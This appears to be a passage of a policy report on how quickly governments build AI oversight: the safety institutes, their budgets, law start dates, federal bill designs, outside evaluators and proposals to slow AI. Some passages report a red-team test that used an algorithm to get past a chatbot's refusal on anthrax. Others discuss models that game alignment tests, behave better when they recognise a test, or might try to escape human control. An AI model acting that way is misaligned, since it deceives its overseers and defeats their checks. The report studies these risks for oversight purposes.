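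| EU AI Office | 24 January 2024 | About 40 safety staff by 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Published results are only a rough sign of expertise, because a body can test models and keep its findings private.

### The British institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce modelled on its Vaccine Taskforce. In June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. At the time, the technology department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. In November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. By May 2024, 13 months after the first announcement, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had published tests of five models, without naming them.

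The UK AI Security Institute, as ministers renamed it in February 2025, now has over 100 technical staff, including senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It describes a "unique structure" within government that lets it operate like a startup. The most visible exemption from ordinary civil service rules concerns pay. Job advertisements in 2025 kept the normal base salary for each grade but added a "technical talent allowance". For the most senior researchers, the total was

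£68,770 + £76,230 = £145,000

The allowance more than doubled the salary, to about $190,000. This narrowed the institute's pay gap but did not close it, since Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers that year often started at around $300,000, excluding shares. Hogarth's direct access to the prime minister also let the taskforce avoid several layers of approval, though recruits still have to wait for security clearance.

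The institute's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, less than a third of the price of the Isambard-AI supercomputer. According to Longterm Wiki, it tested over 30 systems in two years and based its first Frontier AI Trends Report on those tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such test, in which four experts asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm they had written.

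Companies gave the institute access to their models more slowly than it hired staff. They had promised early access at a summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. In November 2024, the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model, which they had run before its release. The British institute has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Such partnerships give its staff knowledge they couldn't get elsewhere, but also give it a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it judges.

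When the institute's name changed from "safety" to "security" in 2025, ministers told it to concentrate on crime and national security and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. Most of its technical work on cyberattacks and biological weapons continued, so the institute lost little expertise.

### The American centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. A director took office in February 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that August to give the institute access to new models. In December 2023, the federal personnel office let agencies hire AI specialists without the usual ranking of candidates. This made hiring faster but did not raise pay, and most federal salaries were capped at about $195,000 in 2025.

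In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST, the center's mission now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". NIST has also begun to write "SI" in places where it used to write "AI". This matches the administration's use of "super intelligence" and may lead to the center being renamed again.

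The centre's budget is a fraction of its British counterpart's. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to a letter from House members published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts other sources of money, and considers that too little for the centre's tasks. NIST's 2027 budget request would raise spending on the centre from $11 million to $28 million but cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14%.

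Even $28 million may not be enough. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that in March the centre was still inviting AI experts to express interest in working there.

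Besides its money problems, the centre may have faced limits on what it could publish. In June 2026 a Republican senator asked the White House about reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His letter came three weeks after an executive order that gave AI security tasks to the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies. The centre has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, so any ban either came later, did not last or did not cover every model. A centre that can't publish its test results may still inform the White House, but it does little for state regulators, foreign governments or the public.

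### The EU AI Office

The European Commission established the AI Office on 24 January 2024, according to OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The EU's AI Act entered into force about six months later. The office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, across the EU. Developers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the office could not enforce those duties for the first year.

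That gap mattered when Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. According to Agence Europe, the Commission answered that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety and that access to models would become mandatory in August 2026. Until then, European officials depended on developers to offer access, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's own specialists.

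Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). The highest fine for a developer of general-purpose models is

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

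The office needs staff to detect breaches. According to Tech Policy Press, Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI counts only about 35 people working on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Forkast, a trade publication, puts the whole office at about 165 people after a recent expansion. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* discusses, recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. If the 40 safety staff are the right starting point, the team would have to grow by

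(160 ÷ 40)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 41% a year

for four years. The British institute grew faster than that from a smaller base. But the AI Office hires many of its specialists on temporary contracts, which EU rules limit to six years, so it will also have to replace people as it grows.

### How long laws take to start

The main duties or powers in some laws begin long after the laws pass. The table shows how many months this takes, counted from the date each law was signed or took effect.

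| Measure | Law in place | Start | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2024 | August 2028 | 48 months |
| Illinois audits of large developers | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 17 months |
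| Most of the SAFE AI Act draft | Not enacted | 18 months after enactment | 18 months |

High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. The rules for these systems were to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. The Commission first proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the process will have taken more than six and a half years for most high-risk systems. One reason for the postponement was that other bodies hadn't finished the technical standards companies would have to follow.

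American states have moved faster where they ask companies mainly for documents and reports. California's law took effect in January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The Illinois law requires yearly independent audits, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Audits require people and methods that reporting doesn't, which may explain why the audit requirement starts later.

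Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the eleven would have required outside audits.

The White House has set much shorter deadlines by acting without legislation. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October 2026 on a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to meet January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They agreed on 3 December, which gave them four weeks to find auditors.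 The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire (2026), in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups had already argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The coalition asked for mandatory independent audits and government standards. It has a good case on enforcement, but the accord may put auditors inside companies at least a year before any of the federal bills could. How much the auditors learn will depend on terms the companies help to write.

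### What three federal bills would require

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much the new regulator would have to do itself.

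| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Approval before release | Not for every model | Required | Government can block a release |
| Federal safety standards | None binding | Conditions for a licence | Binding, set by government |
| Main thing to build | Oversight of the outside evaluators | The same, plus a licensing office | A large testing staff and a set of standards |

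The FRONTIER Act would probably be the quickest to put in place, because outside organisations would do the testing and nobody would have to write binding standards. The regulator would still need enough expertise to tell a good evaluator from a lenient one. It would also have to defend any decision to block a model, which could be hard without a standard the model had failed.

The MONITOR Act would make the regulator a veto point for every advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so officials may already have some practice. But a licensing office can develop a queue, as any permitting agency can. Suppose it has four review teams and each review takes eight weeks. The office can then handle

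4 × 52 ÷ 8 = 26 models a year

If companies submit 36 applications in a year, ten will be waiting at the end of it, and a new applicant will wait about 20 weeks for its review to begin. Companies would press the office to hurry, and hurried reviews could miss the dangers that justified licensing. A fifth and a sixth team would clear the queue if the regulator could find qualified people.

The SAFE AI Act would require the most staff. For example, putting 15 evaluators in each of the six companies that accepted the White House's dates would take 90 people. If each cost $300,000 a year with overheads, together they would cost $27 million a year, almost all of the $28 million that NIST wants for CAISI in 2027. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. To enforce such a limit, officials would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't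 easily game.

Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month wait the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of its measures would begin in September 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human AI researchers. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, so for more than a year the government could stop a model without having the evaluators to judge whether it should.

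### What evaluators could establish at Anthropic

Two of the three bills depend on outside evaluators, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much such evaluators can find out today. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) had been low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

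The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, though it did neither. Access to the internal report still made a difference, because it included examples missing from the public version that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's next reviews had much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according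 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. METR could disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence, and it listed what it could not discuss, but readers can't check the reasoning.

A regulator with legal powers would not need a company's permission to publish its conclusions, although it would probably still have to protect trade secrets. Legal powers would not remove the scientific uncertainty. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to weigh it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human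 control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

Basic statistics add to the difficulty. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without misbehaving is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest rate of misbehaviour that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence:

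p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a model that performs ten million tasks a day would misbehave 30,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves no better when it recognises a test.

Operation Warp Speed could define a successful vaccine before it had one. AI evaluators have no comparable definition of a safe model, so doubling their budgets might produce more tests without clearly establishing whether a model is safe. They can more easily answer narrower questions, such as whether a model will give instructions for a biological weapon to someone who tries hard to extract them.

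### Whether small bodies escape the megaproject problem

Safety institutes are in some ways easier to set up than megaprojects. They need no environmental review or new power line, and even a large cost overrun would hardly matter. The British institute's first 13 months also suggest that modern governments can do some things quickly. Officials had a clear instruction from the prime minister, money at the start and an exemption from normal pay rules, much as the Vaccine Taskforce had.

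The pay gap has so far been less damaging than one might expect. Over 100 technical people have joined the British institute for less than AI companies would pay them, probably because they care about the work or want the experience. We know less about how long they stay. A small body can lose much of its knowledge of a subject such as biological risks when two or three people leave, and losing experienced highway engineers proved expensive in California. Borrowing specialists from AI companies would add staff but make it harder to stay independent.

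Voluntary access is a more serious weakness, because extra staff can't fix it. A company can give an institute a week with a model instead of a month, or withhold the version that its own employees use. It is most likely to do so when a delay would make it lose a lead over competitors. The institutes' early tests show that cooperation is possible while relations are good, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if an institute wanted to stop a profitable release.

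Small bodies may also be easier to redirect than megaprojects. Contractors and local politicians defend a half-built railway, and the money already spent makes it harder to cancel. No statute establishes CAISI, and a new administration can rename it, reassign its staff or order it to stop publishing. Obernolte's bill would make the centre harder to abolish, though Congress could still refuse to fund it.

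The EU's arrangement is sturdier because the AI Office's powers come from a regulation that the Commission can't withdraw on its own. According to Lawfare, the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties didn't change the office's powers over general-purpose models. But the office got those powers more than two and a half years after it opened, and national governments and the European Parliament would have to agree to any change in them. The Commission could use a quicker procedure to update the Act's threshold for the riskiest models, but a new kind of power, such as the authority to limit how fast capabilities grow, would require the full legislative process.

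## Proposals to close the gap in speed

The EU's AI Office waited more than two and a half years for the power to enforce its main rules, and by some forecasts governments have less time than that. Most proposals to close this gap would make the state faster. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies also began arguing for slowing AI down.

| Proposal | What it would change | Cause of delay it addresses |
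|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | One goal gets money, priority and a single leadership | Slow funding and divided decisions |
| Standing readiness | Staff, contracts, funds and legal powers exist before a crisis | Hiring, procurement and lawmaking |
| Delegation | Private bodies test models or price their risks | Shortage of expert public staff |
| AI in government | Officials finish documents, software and analysis sooner | Shortage of staff time |
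| Slowing AI | Governments get more time | None directly |

### Crash programmes

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the call and cites a security argument for government involvement from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

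In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye preferred the vaccine programme as a model. He described a workshop where forecasters and policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, since private companies already lead the field and employ most of the talent. Laye wanted officials to coordinate the companies and set a target of building an AI researcher that achieves a decade of progress in a year. He was certain that a well-coordinated effort would reach that target within a year.

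Either programme would speed up AI, so it would widen the gap unless the government gained enough control to make up for it. It is also hard to check whether the target has been met. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing ran from 1.3 to 3 times, so a buyer who had promised to pay for a doubling could not have told whether to pay. "Safe AI" is also a broad goal, and *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu, 2023) argues that the Warp Speed model would probably fail for a goal as broad as curing cancer, which is many different diseases.

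Europe's version is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries run together. The think tank CFG wants it to pursue several approaches to trustworthy AI with €35 billion over three years, 70 times the cost of the JUPITER supercomputer. This follows Warp Speed's example, but researchers have no agreed test of whether an AI system is trustworthy. The original CERN is also an odd model for a crash programme. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on a proposal by two AI researchers who admire CERN's independence and stability, but those qualities suit decades of research better than a two-year deadline.

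The European Commission has moved faster on a smaller goal. In February 2026 it opened a competition to build an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages, and by June it had chosen a winner, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Officials can easily check which languages the model handles, but it would do little to help the EU supervise other developers' models.

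A crash programme would better suit a specific tool for governing AI, such as hardware that lets inspectors confirm how a data centre uses its chips without seeing the owner's data. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that CAISI and industry develop such tools together, with prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. Buyers would have a definite test of the hardware, because testers could try to cheat it. But the research is at an early stage, so a promise to buy the finished product might not be enough to get it built.

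D’Souza and Snyder, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, show how expensive such promises can be. Suppose that five firms each have to spend $1 billion, with chances of success of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The weakest firm will take part only for a reward of at least $10 billion. If every successful firm gets the same reward, the expected cost is

$10 billion × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = $15 billion

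The government could pay the firms' costs directly for only $5 billion, but the firms would have less reason to finish and could inflate their bills. If it instead paid 85% of the costs upfront and offered a smaller reward for success, the expected total would be $6.5 billion.

### Readiness before a crisis

After the pandemic, American officials tried to make parts of Warp Speed permanent. HHS had relied on the Department of Defense for $90 billion of contracts between 2020 and 2023, so it asked Congress for similar contracting powers of its own. It also created an office called H-CORE to continue the military's logistics work. In April 2023 the Biden administration launched Project NextGen, a $5 billion programme for better Covid-19 vaccines and treatments.

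The results by 2024 were modest. According to D'Souza and Snyder, HHS was still seeking the new powers, and H-CORE lacked the money to mount an emergency response. Project NextGen had awarded about $2 billion, mostly through conventional funding rather than advance purchase commitments.

Older reserves had fared worse. Congress authorised an emergency health fund in 1983 but put no money into it after 1999, and it had been empty for years when Covid-19 arrived. Around 20 million vaccine doses that could have helped against mpox expired in the national stockpile. D'Souza and Snyder therefore propose a task force that would work on a real problem every year to keep its members in practice.

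A reserve for AI would be cheap because it would consist mainly of people. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, three times what its parent agency requested for 2027. Ten years at that level would cost $840 million, less than 5% of the roughly $18 billion spent on Warp Speed. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger permanent body, meant to be useful whether very capable AI arrives soon or much later.

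Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, suggests a part-time reserve of technologists and a special hiring authority for AI experts. Reservists with jobs in industry would keep their skills current, unlike staff who wait years for an emergency. But they might have to judge their own employers. Mahmood also lists the rules that make officials sell their shares as an obstacle to recruitment. Relaxing those rules would speed up hiring, but a regulator whose staff own stock in AI companies would have trouble appearing impartial.

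Governments can also prepare legal triggers. Fist and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and steering resources away from them once a company crosses a threshold. That way, officials would debate the threshold before a crisis.

Governments already have some powers to act quickly. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. But stopping a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research.

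### Private evaluators and insurers

Delegation saves time because outside evaluators already have staff whom a government would need months or years to recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says every leading AI company should give evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine both the finished models and how companies train them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

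Bank supervisors, however, work for a regulator that can give the bank orders. METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic with its permission, and the company can cut evidence from what they publish. The White House has also relied on the companies' consent. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

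A regulator could reduce conflicts of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on AI companies. It would not have to repeat all their work. If an evaluator makes a serious error in a fifth of its reviews, the chance of finding at least one error by rechecking ten of them is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

This assumes that the regulator's staff can recognise errors in the reviews they recheck. If they can't, rechecking more reviews won't help. Delegation therefore reduces the number of experts a state needs, but the state still needs some who are at least as good as the evaluators.

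Insurers could help regulate AI developers if the law made developers liable for harm and required them to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to demand safeguards and charge careless companies more. This works well for car accidents, which are common enough to price and small enough to pay for, but an AI catastrophe is neither. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and that it and its insurer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm to society is $1 billion a year, but the expected cost to the two firms is only $100 million. They would have too little reason to prevent the accident, so the state would still have to set safety requirements.

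### AI in government

Governments could also use AI to do their own work faster, as Mahmood urges. Measured results from public agencies are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from tests of private office work. In Epoch AI's tests, the leading models still fell short of its standard for an employee, so AI may be more useful for writing drafts for officials to check than for making decisions.

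Faster drafting helps only with the part of a process that consists of work:

new duration = waiting time + working time ÷ speed-up

The Utah railway's review took 30 months. About 22 of those went on preparing the draft and final statements, and the other eight on public comments and the wait for a decision. If AI had made the preparation ten times as fast, the review would have taken

8 + 22 ÷ 10 ≈ 10 months

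This is optimistic, because preparing a statement also involves fieldwork and waiting for other agencies. The lawsuit would still have ended 41 months after the approval, so the whole dispute would have shrunk from 71 months to about 51. Opponents can use AI too. If it lets them file many more detailed objections, officials will have more to answer and will lose some of the time saved.

In a monitoring regime, AI could compare chip sales with customs records and flag mismatches for an analyst. But ordinary software could have flagged the export control agency's backlog of overdue checks. A regulator that relies on AI for harder judgements must be able to catch the AI's mistakes, such as the inflated scores that automated graders gave on the Remote Labor Index.

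### Slowing AI down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It acknowledged that these tools don't yet exist. Amodei took up the idea in September. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legal speed limits. Anthropic would bear some of the cost, though the limits could also help it keep its lead over competitors.

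Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies want a shared limit. Suppose that two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. A penalty can change this. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* and impose a penalty *F*, slowing down together is stable when

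4 − q × F < 3, or q × F > 1

If inspectors catch half of the cheats, the penalty has to exceed 2. Without monitoring, the chance of catching a cheat (*q*) is zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter cheating. Slowing AI therefore depends on a monitoring body, one of the institutions that governments have been slow to build.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies could start building the monitoring themselves. Each would log how it uses its chips and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research that makes models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year.

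Such a cap weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total computing power doubled every year, 15% of it would equal the original 64% after

log₂(64 ÷ 15) ≈ 2.1 years

Larsen and Dean think the delay would most likely not be enough on its own, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. A year might be long enough to recruit evaluators and begin collecting reports, but an international verification system might take seven to ten years.

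Limits could also apply to the models themselves. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Researchers often convert it to perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next piece of text about as well as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Companies would agree not to train models below a given loss until they could monitor them well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a company could make a model more capable without changing its loss. Testing abilities directly instead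 would also be difficult. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The main argument against slowing down is that it would postpone benefits such as new medicines. Politics is another obstacle. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that antitrust law might prevent companies from coordinating, and that Beijing rejected the idea in September. Singer thinks China may reconsider if its own models begin to show catastrophic risks.

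Many Americans fear that a domestic limit would let China take the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that the limit would also slow Chinese companies, because they train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. This effect would fade as Chinese companies caught up, and the best Chinese open model is already only about three months behind.

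### The risk of hurrying

A government that acts quickly may choose the wrong rules. Fist and colleagues support early preparation, but they worry that a frightened public could push politicians into poorly reasoned measures, such as a ban on new data centres. They also warn against creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

How much this matters depends on how easily a government can correct its mistakes. Let D be the cost of waiting a year, W the yearly cost of a bad rule and c the number of years needed to replace it. If waiting reduces the probability of choosing a bad rule from p₁ to p₂, acting now is better when

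D > (p₁ − p₂) × W × c

Suppose a year of study would reduce the probability that a rule is bad from 50% to 30%, and that a bad rule costs $10 billion a year. If the government can replace the rule within a year, acting now makes sense when delay costs more than $2 billion. If replacing it takes ten years, delay has to cost more than $20 billion.

Legislators can make mistakes easier to correct by giving new powers an expiry date. But companies may wait for unwelcome rules to lapse, and a weakly protected institution is easy for a hostile administration to redirect, as CAISI's history suggests. Some measures are also riskier to rush than others. A government can easily drop a useless reporting duty, while a licensing office may outlive its purpose because companies that already hold licences benefit from keeping competitors out.
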